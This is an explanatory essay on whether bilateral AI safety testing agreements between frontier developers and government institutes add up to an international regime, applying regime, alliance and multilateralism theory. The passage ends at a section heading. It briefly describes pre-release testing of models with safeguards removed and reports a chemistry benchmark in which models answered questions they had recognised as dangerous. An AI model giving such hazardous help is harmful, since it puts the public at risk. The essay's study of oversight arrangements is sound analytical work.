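# Do Bilateral AI Agreements Add Up to an International Regime?

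## The agreements in question and the basic terms

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has arrangements with government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. The company shares what it learns about the abilities and risks of its models, and in some of these countries government scientists test a new model before its public release. Other AI companies have signed similar agreements, and governments have signed them with one another. Most of the agreements have only two parties, and most are statements of intent. Scholars of international relations call a body of shared rules on one subject a *regime*, and they have other terms for looser or narrower arrangements. It is an open question which term fits these agreements.

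The four arrangements differ more than Anthropic's announcement of the Australian one suggests. The company said that agreement mirrors its arrangements with institutes in the other three countries, and it mentioned early access and the sharing of technical information. The American memorandum of 2024 gives officials access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's notice *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Japanese memorandum of October 2025 is an agreement to exchange information and good practice on evaluating models. The summary in Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) does not mention access before release. In its announcement of the Japanese deal, Anthropic referred to "ongoing work" with the UK institute and used the words "formal agreements"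 only for the American one.

Two more agreements have followed. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that covers safety tests in Korean and exchanges about cyber threats. An agreement with Singapore followed in October. It also covers testing but gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release, according to a company official in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

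Governments also make agreements with each other. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. Britain, Australia and Anthropic therefore have three arrangements, one for each pair, although a single agreement might have covered all three parties.

### Treaties, memoranda, alliances and regimes

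A *bilateral* agreement has two parties, like the tax agreements that stop two countries from taxing the same salary twice. A *plurilateral* agreement is one text that several parties accept, but that is not open to all states or that most states have not accepted. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, for example, binds only the members that chose to join it. A *multilateral* agreement is one text that most states accept, such as the postal convention under which a letter from Kenya reaches an address in Peru. Ten bilateral agreements with identical wording are still ten texts, and accepting one creates no obligations to the parties to the other nine.

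Other terms concern legal force. A *treaty* binds the states that join it under international law, as the 1986 Channel Tunnel treaty binds Britain and France. A *memorandum of understanding* (MoU) is a written statement of what the parties intend to do, usually without legal force, such as one that two universities sign before exchanging students. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the American memoranda of that year as non-binding. A company cannot join a treaty, so whatever Anthropic agrees with a government is either a contract or a statement of intent.

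Arrangements also differ in purpose. An *alliance*, such as NATO, is an arrangement by which some states promise one another support against an outside threat or rival. The political scientist Stephen Krasner defines a *regime* as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Civil aviation has a regime, so a Brazilian pilot and a Turkish air traffic controller who have never met know what to expect of each other. An *international organisation*, such as the World Health Organization, is a body that states set up, with members and usually a staff.

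A regime is different from an organisation, though people often confuse the two. A regime does not need a headquarters. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty, which came into force in 1961, had no permanent secretariat until 2004, but their scientists worked on the continent under common rules. It is also possible for an organisation to exist without governing anything. The League of Nations existed in law until 1946, years after governments had stopped bringing their serious disputes to it.

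An agreement's form doesn't determine what it does. The alliance between the United States and Japan rests on a bilateral treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which a group of states coordinates limits on missile exports, has no treaty. Most AI agreements are bilateral and non-binding, which is some evidence against a regime but doesn't by itself show that none exists.

### Frontier AI and the reasons for early access

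*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

Few companies build frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major American developers in May 2026: Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety practices that September. The boundary of the group is unclear, but every company on either list is American. The main competition comes from China, where Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Britain has no major developer of its own, as The Indian Express' *UK given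 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. Like Britain, most governments that want to examine a frontier model must ask a foreign company for it.

Governments ask to test models before release partly because the developers themselves don't know exactly what they have made. Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann said of a newly trained model that "nobody really knows exactly what its capabilities are," in CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. A government that waits for the launch learns what a model can do no earlier than the criminals who might misuse it. If testers find a weakness before then, the developer can fix it before millions of people have access, which is the UK government's argument for its own testing.

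Early testing also gives defenders time. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital fix those flaws first. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, two British government pilots used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

International competition is a motive alongside safety. The American announcement of May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" as one purpose. A government can want the same test results both to protect the public and to gain an advantage over a rival. Much of the disagreement about what these agreements are comes from different views of which motive is stronger.

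Access is a bigger problem with some models than with others. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, so the US institute could assess it after release without an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models but keep them on computers the companies control. A government can examine those models before release only if the company consents.

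### What safety institutes do, and what they are called

A *safety institute* is a government body that tests frontier AI models, whatever its official name. For a test before release, the developer gives the institute access to the model, often in a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon, and testing without them shows what the model could do if somebody got past its refusals. The testers try the model on dangerous tasks in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, then report their findings to the developer. In the United States, according to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

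One recent example of this work is DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions accurately. In most cases, they answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Both a developer and a government whose citizens will use the model would want to know that.

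The US and UK institutes, the two largest, have both done a fair amount of testing. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. The UK institute had tested over 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, according to a minister's written reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November 2024 the two ran their first joint evaluation, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

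Testing does not amount to regulation, and the same ministerial reply describes the British work as voluntary collaboration with the developers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator with power to compel access and to set conditions for release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's view that the UK institute has first-rate technical skill but still relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

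The British body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most documents on the agreements use. In autumn 2026, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order covers the same technologies as before, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explained, so the new name does not imply a new kind of machine.

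CAISSI's duties go well beyond safety testing. Besides voluntary agreements with developers, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing the AI systems of "adversaries", guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and working for American dominance of international standards. A foreign institute that cooperates with CAISSI is thus working with a fellow tester that also advocates for American industry.

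### Why the classification matters

Whether the agreements form a regime affects who has grounds to complain when one party stops doing what it said it would. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. Probably no one broke a promise, since the British agreements are voluntary. If the agreements are separate deals, the affair concerned only London, Washington and the companies. If they are parts of a regime, Japan and Australia also had a stake in it, because a refusal in one place weakens a rule they also depend on.

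The answer also matters to countries with no agreement or only a limited one. After a string of incidents with AI systems in 2026, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, told an interviewer that his country and many others wanted full and immediate transparency when something goes wrong. Anthropic's regional head of policy said the company would inform governments as quickly as it responsibly could. Under a regime, a government could point to a general rule about what "as quickly as it responsibly could" means. Under separate deals, it can rely only on the terms of its own memorandum, or on the company's promise if it has no memorandum.

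Outsiders can't rely on rules they can't see, either. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which American companies had given the UK institute their newest models before release, the minister declined to give what he called a running commentary, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. A bank in a third country may have no way to find out whether a model went through government testing.

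The classification also bears on how long the arrangements are likely to last. In June 2026 the UK institute was one of a handful of organisations that had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, three days after the launch of Fable 5, a US government directive restricted access to the company's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses the directive alongside a new executive order that lets the United States preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The request to withhold models from British testers followed in September, and Washington reversed it in October. Asked how durable the restored access was, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone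 else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that the testing would go ahead.

The American institute has had three names under two presidents, and it renegotiated its 2024 agreements to suit the second president's priorities. As of May 2026 it had no permanent basis in law. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet Tom's Hardware observed that the institute's core work, testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, had stayed largely the same through the change of government. The agreements would be more than deals if they constrained later officials whom they didn't suit, but a few years of practice are not much to judge by.

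There are four main views of what the agreements add up to. The most generous is that a regime already exists, because governments and companies now share expectations about how to test frontier models and what to tell one another. The second is that the agreements are alliances led by the United States, which controls access to most of the leading models and can grant it to friends and deny it to rivals. Sceptics argue that the commitments are too weak to count as a meaningful regime, since the parties can withdraw when they like and might have behaved the same way without an agreement. The last is that no regime exists yet, but one can grow out of a bilateral network as institutes copy one another's texts and methods until common rules take hold.

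## How to tell a regime from an alliance or a set of separate deals

Whether the AI agreements form a regime depends partly on what the word means. Most scholars start from the definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

### The four parts of a regime

The agreements that protect the ozone layer contain all four parts of the definition. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, in this case that certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone and that states ought to prevent this. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as the duty to cut the use of those chemicals and the right of poorer countries to do so more slowly. Rules are specific instructions, such as the year by which a country must stop producing a particular chemical. Decision-making procedures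 are the usual ways of reaching and carrying out joint decisions, including the regular meetings at which governments tighten the timetable.

The line between a norm and a rule is not sharp. According to *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995), a norm is often so general that nobody can tell whether a particular act breaks it. For example, a government that has promised to lower trade barriers if others do the same can defend almost any tariff. A rule that sets a timetable for lowering them leaves much less room for argument.

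Any of the four parts can be implicit. Young likewise argued in *International Regimes* that a regime depends on expectations continuing to converge and can work without formal texts. An unwritten habit among testers in London and Washington could therefore count towards a regime, while a signed memorandum would not be enough if neither side expected the other to follow it.

Krasner gives principles and norms more weight than rules and procedures because principles and norms define the regime. Governments can add a chemical to the ozone list, or change how they vote, and still have the same regime. If they decided that the ozone layer was not their concern, the regime would end or a different one would replace it.

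People can disagree about which kind of change has taken place. Equal treatment of all members was a basic norm of the post-war trade regime, which was built on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). By the early 1980s the industrialised countries were all breaking that norm by giving special tariff preferences to poorer ones. The rich countries presented the preferences as temporary exceptions that would end as the poorer countries developed. Spokespeople for the poorer countries saw them as a move to a different principle, redistribution. Looking at the tariffs could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the new rules meant.

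A regime can also weaken without changing. Governments that bug embassies or give spies diplomatic cover break the rules that protect diplomats, but they do it secretly, which suggests they don't dispute the principle behind those rules. Krasner contrasts them with Iran, where groups acting with the government's approval seized American diplomats and so challenged the principle.

The distinction matters for the American testing agreements, which officials renegotiated under a new president. If the officials changed only the methods and paperwork, any regime the agreements belonged to survived. If they changed the purpose from preventing harm to beating foreign competitors, they replaced the principle.

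### Why governments might want more than separate deals

*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) distinguishes a regime from the many agreements that governments make for a single purpose, such as lowering a tariff or keeping an exchange rate within limits. It describes a regime as a framework that makes such agreements easier to reach. Most of these agreements are "nested" inside a wider arrangement. For example, when the United States, Japan and the European Community agreed to cut a particular tariff, GATT's norms and procedures affected what they could agree.

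Building a framework takes effort, so Keohane asked why governments don't just make each deal as they need it. His answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that parties whose actions harm one another can still bargain to an efficient result if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has full information and bargaining takes no money or effort. World politics never meets any of these conditions. A regime is therefore worth having if it clarifies who is responsible for what, improves the parties' information or makes agreements easier to reach.

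AI agreements probably form a framework if a new institute can join by accepting existing rules on what counts as a dangerous ability, when testers receive a model and who may see the results. If every institute has to negotiate these points from scratch, there are only separate deals. Copying another country's memorandum falls somewhere in between, because it saves drafting work but gives neither country a say in how the other interprets its own text.

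Keohane compares regimes to long-term contracts, whose main use is to give the parties stable expectations of one another. A regime is not a government. Its members often bend or renegotiate the rules, and enforcement is rarely automatic, so one broken promise or the lack of a court doesn't rule out a regime.

In Krasner's view, an arrangement that changes whenever power or interests shift is not a regime. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the limits combatants observed in the Korean War were not a regime, because they rested on short-term calculation. Members of a regime sometimes accept a loss now because they expect others to do the same for them later. Similarly, someone who drives a friend to the airport does not expect a lift of the same length the next day.

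### Ruggie's account of multilateralism

A common definition of multilateralism requires only that three or more states coordinate their policies. Ruggie, in *Multilateralism* (1992), objected that this would include arrangements people had always regarded as bilateral. He focused instead on how the parties treat one another.

He defines a multilateral arrangement as one that coordinates three or more states on the basis of general principles of conduct. A general principle applies to a whole class of actions, regardless of who is involved or what would suit the parties at the time. The most-favoured-nation rule in trade is an example. If Canada lowers its tariff on Italian shoes, it must do the same for shoes from every other member. Collective security also rests on a general principle, that all members must resist any aggressor. An alliance commits state A to help B if C attacks it, while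 collective security also commits A to help C if B is the attacker.

General principles make the group *indivisible* in the matter they cover, so what one member does to another concerns all the rest. Ruggie stressed that states create this indivisibility through their behavior. For example, a war between two countries need not involve a third, but members of a collective security scheme act as if it involved them all. When such arrangements succeed, members also come to expect *diffuse reciprocity*, a rough balance of benefits across the group and over time. Bilateral deals depend on *specific reciprocity*, in which each party wants an acceptable return from each partner at all times.

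### Germany's trade agreements of the 1930s

Ruggie's main example of a trade system that was not multilateral is Nazi Germany's. From 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank, made trade agreements with individual countries, mostly smaller and weaker states in eastern Europe, the Balkans and Latin America. Each agreement fixed the goods the two countries would exchange, the quantities and the prices. The partners typically sold raw materials and bought German manufactures.

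*Clearing* let countries such as Germany and Romania trade without foreign currency. When a German firm bought Romanian grain, it paid marks to the German central bank, and Romania's central bank paid the exporter in lei. Payments for German exports worked the same way in reverse. The two governments negotiated the total that could pass through the accounts and used artificial exchange rates.

Germany often deliberately bought more from a trading partner than it sold to it, which left the partner with a claim on Germany. The partner could use the claim only by investing in Germany or buying overpriced German goods, so it came to depend on Germany as a supplier as well as a customer.

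The system linked many countries through similar devices, and its design would have allowed it to cover the world. Ruggie still did not count it as multilateral, because a concession to one partner gave the others nothing. Bargaining in pairs did not by itself disqualify it. GATT members also negotiated many tariff cuts in pairs, but they had to extend the results to all members. Ruggie quotes the trade specialist William Diebold, who observed that Schacht's bilateral agreements were basically different from those of Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state in the same years. Hull's agreements generally carried a most-favoured-nation clause, so a tariff cut for one partner also applied to others.

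Two networks of bilateral agreements can have the same pattern of links but work in opposite ways. With AI, much depends on whether what one institute obtains, such as early access to a model or warning of a flaw, also reaches the others.

An arrangement that fails Ruggie's test can still be a regime. Ruggie said that Schacht's system met all of Krasner's criteria, and that two states could form a regime on their own. His claim about Schacht is debatable, because Krasner also expected members to act from some sense of general obligation, which is hard to find in a scheme based on bargaining over trade product by product. Still, Krasner's test is whether expectations converge around the rules, whereas Ruggie's is whether the rules apply to all members alike. A network centred on Washington, in which everyone knows and accepts that each partner gets different terms, could pass Krasner's test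 and fail Ruggie's.

### Alliances, threats and risks

Political scientists disagree about how formal an alliance must be. Stephen Walt counts informal security cooperation between states as well as formal treaties. Glenn Snyder defines an alliance as a formal association of states for using force, or refraining from it, against states outside the group. Both definitions limit alliances to states, so a memorandum between a government and a company cannot itself be an alliance, though it may support one between governments.

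In a 1999 essay, Keohane and Celeste Wallander classified security arrangements more finely, by who may join, what kind of danger the members face and how developed the rules are. The essay is reprinted in Keohane (2002), *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*.

A *threat* comes from an actor that has the means to do harm and that others believe intends to. A *risk* is a danger that remains when nobody has both the means and the intention. For example, two cautious states can each mistake the other's defensive weapons for preparations to attack, and drift into a conflict neither wanted. An *exclusive* arrangement leaves out the states its members worry about, while an *inclusive* one brings them in. *International Security Institutions* makes the same distinction and describes inclusive bodies as meant mainly to make the participants safer from one another.

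Exclusive arrangements are better for dealing with threats because the members can pool their strength and signal that they will resist. Dealing with risks works better when the arrangement is inclusive, since the states most likely to end up in a conflict they didn't intend need to exchange information with each other.

An arrangement is more developed when its members share expectations, its rules are specific and different members have different jobs. An exclusive group that faces a threat and has few rules is an *alignment*, such as the coalition against Iraq in 1990–1, which included both Syria and the United States. A group of this kind with well-developed rules is an *alliance*, such as NATO. Wallander and Keohane call an inclusive, well-developed arrangement for dealing with risks a *security management institution*. Their examples include the Organization for Security and Cooperation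 in Europe, to which both Russia and the United States belong.

Wallander and Keohane had military force in mind, so their terms have to be broadened somewhat to cover AI. An accident with a powerful model is closer to a risk, and a rival government's plan to attack with one is closer to a threat. An arrangement for finding flaws early would resemble security management if any country with competent testers, including China, could join. A group of friendly governments that kept the results from China would look more like an alignment or, with fuller rules, an alliance.

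An alliance can also be a regime. NATO is an alliance, but Ruggie regarded its internal workings as multilateral because an attack on any member called for a response from all. Keohane listed alliances among the regimes that states design to disadvantage outsiders. The AI agreements could therefore be both an alliance and a regime, in which case the regime would exist partly to exclude others.

### Written rules, shared expectations and legal force

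Some scholars look for regimes in written rules and others in behaviour. Levy and colleagues treated formality and the convergence of expectations as separate scales, which gives four combinations of high and low.

| | Expectations do not converge | Expectations converge |
|---|---|---|
| Little formality | No regime | Tacit regime |
| Explicit rules | Dead-letter regime | Classic regime |

The truces of the Bosnian war were dead letters because their explicit terms did little to govern what the armies did. The spheres of influence that the superpowers respected after the Second World War were a tacit regime. The trade and ozone regimes are classic regimes. Some scholars use the term *nonregime* for cases where people might have expected a regime but find none.

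The rules in the bottom row must be written but need not be legally binding, so memoranda can supply them. Levy and colleagues use three signs to judge whether conduct follows the rules: clear violations are rare, the harmed parties protest by appealing to the rules, and the violators don't deny that the rules apply.

Legal force is a separate matter. Kenneth Abbott, Keohane and three colleagues measure it on three scales in a 2000 essay in the same collection. *Obligation* is how far a commitment legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how exactly the text states what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes.

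An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two sides in the Cold War agreed on principles for security in Europe, was moderately precise, but it delegated little authority and its signatories expressly declined to make it binding. Non-binding AI memoranda are close to the Helsinki text on obligation, however they score on the other two.

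Scores can change over time. The ozone convention of 1985 was binding but mostly general, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. International monetary rules lost legal force when governments moved from fixed to floating exchange rates. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues don't assume that more law is better. They also leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can ask whether legal force improves compliance.

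An arrangement with low scores can still be a regime. The essay places spheres of influence near the bottom of all three scales, yet Levy and colleagues count the superpowers' spheres as a tacit regime. The scales can show how easily a party could legally leave an AI agreement, but not whether the other parties expect it to stay.

### Objections to the idea of a regime

The British scholar Susan Strange thought the study of regimes was a mistake. In *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), she called it a fad and criticised the concept as imprecise, biased towards order, static and too centred on states. As Krasner reports, she also argued that the arrangements people call regimes are easily upset when bargaining power or national interests change. If she is right, scholars learn more from studying the interests behind an arrangement than from deciding whether to call it a regime.

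Levy and colleagues respond to the criticism that "regime" is a vague term by starting with rules, the most concrete of the four parts, and by asking each scholar to state which kind of regime they mean. This stops people from misunderstanding one another, but two careful scholars can still look at the same agreements and disagree about whether a regime exists.

Strange's complaint that the regime concept focuses too much on states has less force here. *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'*, a later reply, argues that she exaggerated how far the concept committed scholars to a static and state-centred picture. Krasner's definition refers to actors, which can include companies such as the AI developers.

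NATO offers a test of her claim that regimes are fragile. Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly by power, predicted that NATO would fall apart after the Soviet Union collapsed. Wallander and Keohane pointed out that by 1999 it was taking in new members. They believed it had adapted because it had always managed relations among its members as well as facing an enemy. NATO's survival counts against the idea that such arrangements collapse as soon as their original purpose disappears. It doesn't prove that the rules kept the members together, because the members may simply have still wanted the same things.

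Another objection is that the idea of a regime can become circular. Some contributors to Krasner's special issue held that no pattern of behaviour lasts long without a regime forming around it. Someone might notice AI companies letting governments test their models, conclude that a regime exists, and then use the regime to explain the testing. That explanation would only repeat the observation, and the companies might have allowed the tests because they wanted government contracts or free advice on security.

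Levy and colleagues accept that definitions based on behaviour carry this danger, but they also warn that definitions based only on texts include a great many "paper regimes". Their solution is to record the texts and the expectations separately. Some circularity remains, because one of their three signs, the rarity of violations, is a measure of behaviour. The other two are more useful here because they concern how people react when someone breaks a rule. The most informative cases are those in which a party followed a rule against its short-term interest.

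### Six tests for the AI agreements

Together, these definitions yield six tests. None of the scholars devised their definitions for AI, so applying the tests to AI agreements extends their ideas to a new subject. Each test allows for partial passes.

The test of *shared aims* is based on what Krasner calls principles. The agreements pass if governments and developers have roughly the same reasons for testing a model, such as concern that it may have dangerous abilities its developers haven't noticed. They fail if one government tests to protect the public, another tests to stay ahead of China, and developers take part only to win contracts. Most people have mixed motives, so the aims need only overlap enough for the parties to agree on what testers should look for.

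Krasner requires rules, and Ruggie adds that they must be general. A rule that every developer must offer its strongest models to any recognised institute a month before release would meet Ruggie's requirement. Agreements fail it if each institute gets whichever models and dates it negotiated, even if the agreements' opening paragraphs are identical.

*Shared procedures or institutions* correspond to the last part of Krasner's definition and to the developed rules that Wallander and Keohane look for in an alliance. The institutes would meet this criterion if they had a settled way of running tests, accepting one another's results and revising the method. A single joint evaluation or an occasional exchange of papers on good practice would not be enough.

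The test of *obligations that matter beyond each pair* draws on Ruggie's concepts of indivisibility and diffuse reciprocity. When a company turns the British institute away, the agreements pass if the other parties accept that Japan or Australia may complain, rather than treating the refusal as purely Britain's business. It would also be a good sign if institutes shared serious findings with others without asking for something in return each time.

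The *effect on conduct* criterion draws on Krasner's idea that expectations must converge, and the signs to look for come from Levy and colleagues. Agreements clearly meet it only if someone has done what they would rather not have done, such as a developer that delayed a profitable launch because the testers had not finished. Protests that appeal to an agreement also count, but they are weaker evidence. If testing happens only when the developer finds it convenient, the agreements fail this criterion, since the same tests might have taken place without them.

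*Survival when interests or governments change* follows from Krasner's distinction between regimes and temporary arrangements, and it also tests Strange's claim. An agreement passes if a later government or company leadership keeps to it even though they would not have signed it, and fails if its terms lapse or reverse whenever the people in charge change. An agreement that everyone still wants has not yet been tested.

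No single definition asks for all six in so many words. The table shows what each of the main ones requires.

| Test | Krasner: a regime | Ruggie: multilateral form | Wallander and Keohane: an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | Yes | Not separately | A shared threat |
| General rules | Rules, but terms may differ between members | Yes | Rules for members |
| Shared procedures or institutions | Yes, even if informal | Not separately | Yes |
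| Obligations beyond each pair | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Effect on conduct | Expectations must converge | Not separately | Members must share expectations |
| Survival | Yes | Not separately | No, but developed rules make it likelier |

Levy and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They count explicit rules alone as a dead-letter regime, and expectations that converge around informal rules as a tacit regime.

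The verdict depends on which tests the AI agreements pass. If they fail only on general rules and on obligations beyond each pair, they are a regime by Krasner's definition but not a multilateral one. If they have common rules on paper that shape neither expectations nor conduct, they are a dead letter. A group of governments that cooperates against a rival it keeps out is an alignment or an alliance, and it may be a regime as well. Several overlapping sets of rules with nobody in charge would make a *regime complex*. If each agreement has its own purpose and terms, and nobody outside the pair relies on it, they are separate deals, however many there are.

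## What the bilateral AI agreements say

Whether the agreements contain general rules, and whether they create obligations beyond the two parties to each, depends largely on their wording, which is not always public. Australia and Canada have published their full memorandum on AI safety, and Britain publishes memoranda with AI companies. The public version of the agreement between the United States and Britain is a summary. The US government's agreements with developers are known only from press releases, and NIST appears never to have released the texts.

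An agreement may contain terms that its summary leaves out, such as a way of settling disputes. In the Australia–Canada text, the clauses on confidentiality, costs, disputes and withdrawal take up more space than the list of joint work, but a one-page announcement would omit most of them.

The American government also keeps confidential an AI framework that may now matter more than its agreements. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets officials vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before public release, if the developer volunteers. In September a coalition of advocates asked him to publish the framework behind the order, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

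### What governments promise one another

The United States and Britain signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, do joint research and look into exchanging staff. They wanted the programme to be "interoperable", so that each institute could use the other's methods without starting again. The subtitle of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* went further, describing the institutes as working "seamlessly" with each other. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a British minister presents the memorandum as a way to follow through on the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

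A later technology agreement between the two governments also has a clause on the institutes. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart, the institutes' shared mission is to promote "secure AI innovation". The activities are much like those of 2024, with work on measurement, standards and advanced models, and staff exchanges. But the stated purpose has moved some way from safety towards industry, and the clause now appears in a list that also includes promoting American and British AI exports.

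Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024, while Canada was still setting up its institute. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) gives little detail about testing but specifies that the British institute would share its priority access to a national computing facility with the Canadians for joint research. Both institutes also planned to work with the American one on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the social systems in which people use AI. The two governments planned to write a memorandum of understanding later.

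Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026 with more emphasis on security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible standards and hold regular exchanges on frontier models and testing methods. They will also send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement does not mention the shared computers, the American institute or the planned memorandum. The language on staff exchanges has become weaker. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for exchanges and secondments, and in 2026 they said they were exploring them.

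Australia signed agreements with Canada in March 2026 and with Britain in May. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) reproduces the Canadian agreement in full. It has the firmest timetable of any of these agreements. Each country had 30 days to name the officials in charge, and together they had 180 days to write a workplan, which made it due around the start of September. Cooperation "may include" joint research on testing methods, common standards, staff exchanges and studies of deepfakes, but none of this is required, and neither country has to spend extra money.

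The agreement with Britain covers similar topics, judging from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The two countries will share information on what new models can do and how best to test them, carry out joint research, and support the international network of safety institutes. Australia was still establishing its own institute when it signed.

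These four agreements connect only four countries, and all four belong to Five Eyes.

### What companies promise governments

The American agreements with developers are mainly about testing. The 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI emphasize national security more. According to NIST, the government's testers regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. NIST also said the drafters had left room to respond quickly as AI advances, which suggests that much of the detail can be decided later.

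OpenAI and Anthropic no longer work with the US government under the terms they accepted in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that their partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributed the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to Trump's AI Action Plan. Neither version is public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the purpose of the agreements or only administrative details.

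NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations includes tests both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by company or date. The total could therefore reflect steady testing of every developer or a great deal of work on one.

The British memoranda with companies are wider in scope. They deal largely with how the government can use AI and how the companies can help the British economy, and security is only one part. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore AI tools that would help people find public services online. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI agreed to look for ways to deliver the government's plans for AI infrastructure. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI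 opportunities* (2025), Cohere, a Canadian developer, offered its newest models to researchers on two government fellowship schemes and agreed to exchange good practice on AI in defence.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the longest of the four. It covers help with automated laboratories, priority access to scientific AI tools for British researchers, and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

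The four companies' promises on security research differ in strength. Anthropic and Google DeepMind "will" continue or deepen their work with the UK AI Security Institute. For OpenAI, the work "may" include a new programme for sharing technical information, and for Cohere it "may" include exploring research with the institute. Google DeepMind also has a research memorandum with the institute. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum provides for shared data and joint publications, and the early topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

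### What Australia and Anthropic wanted

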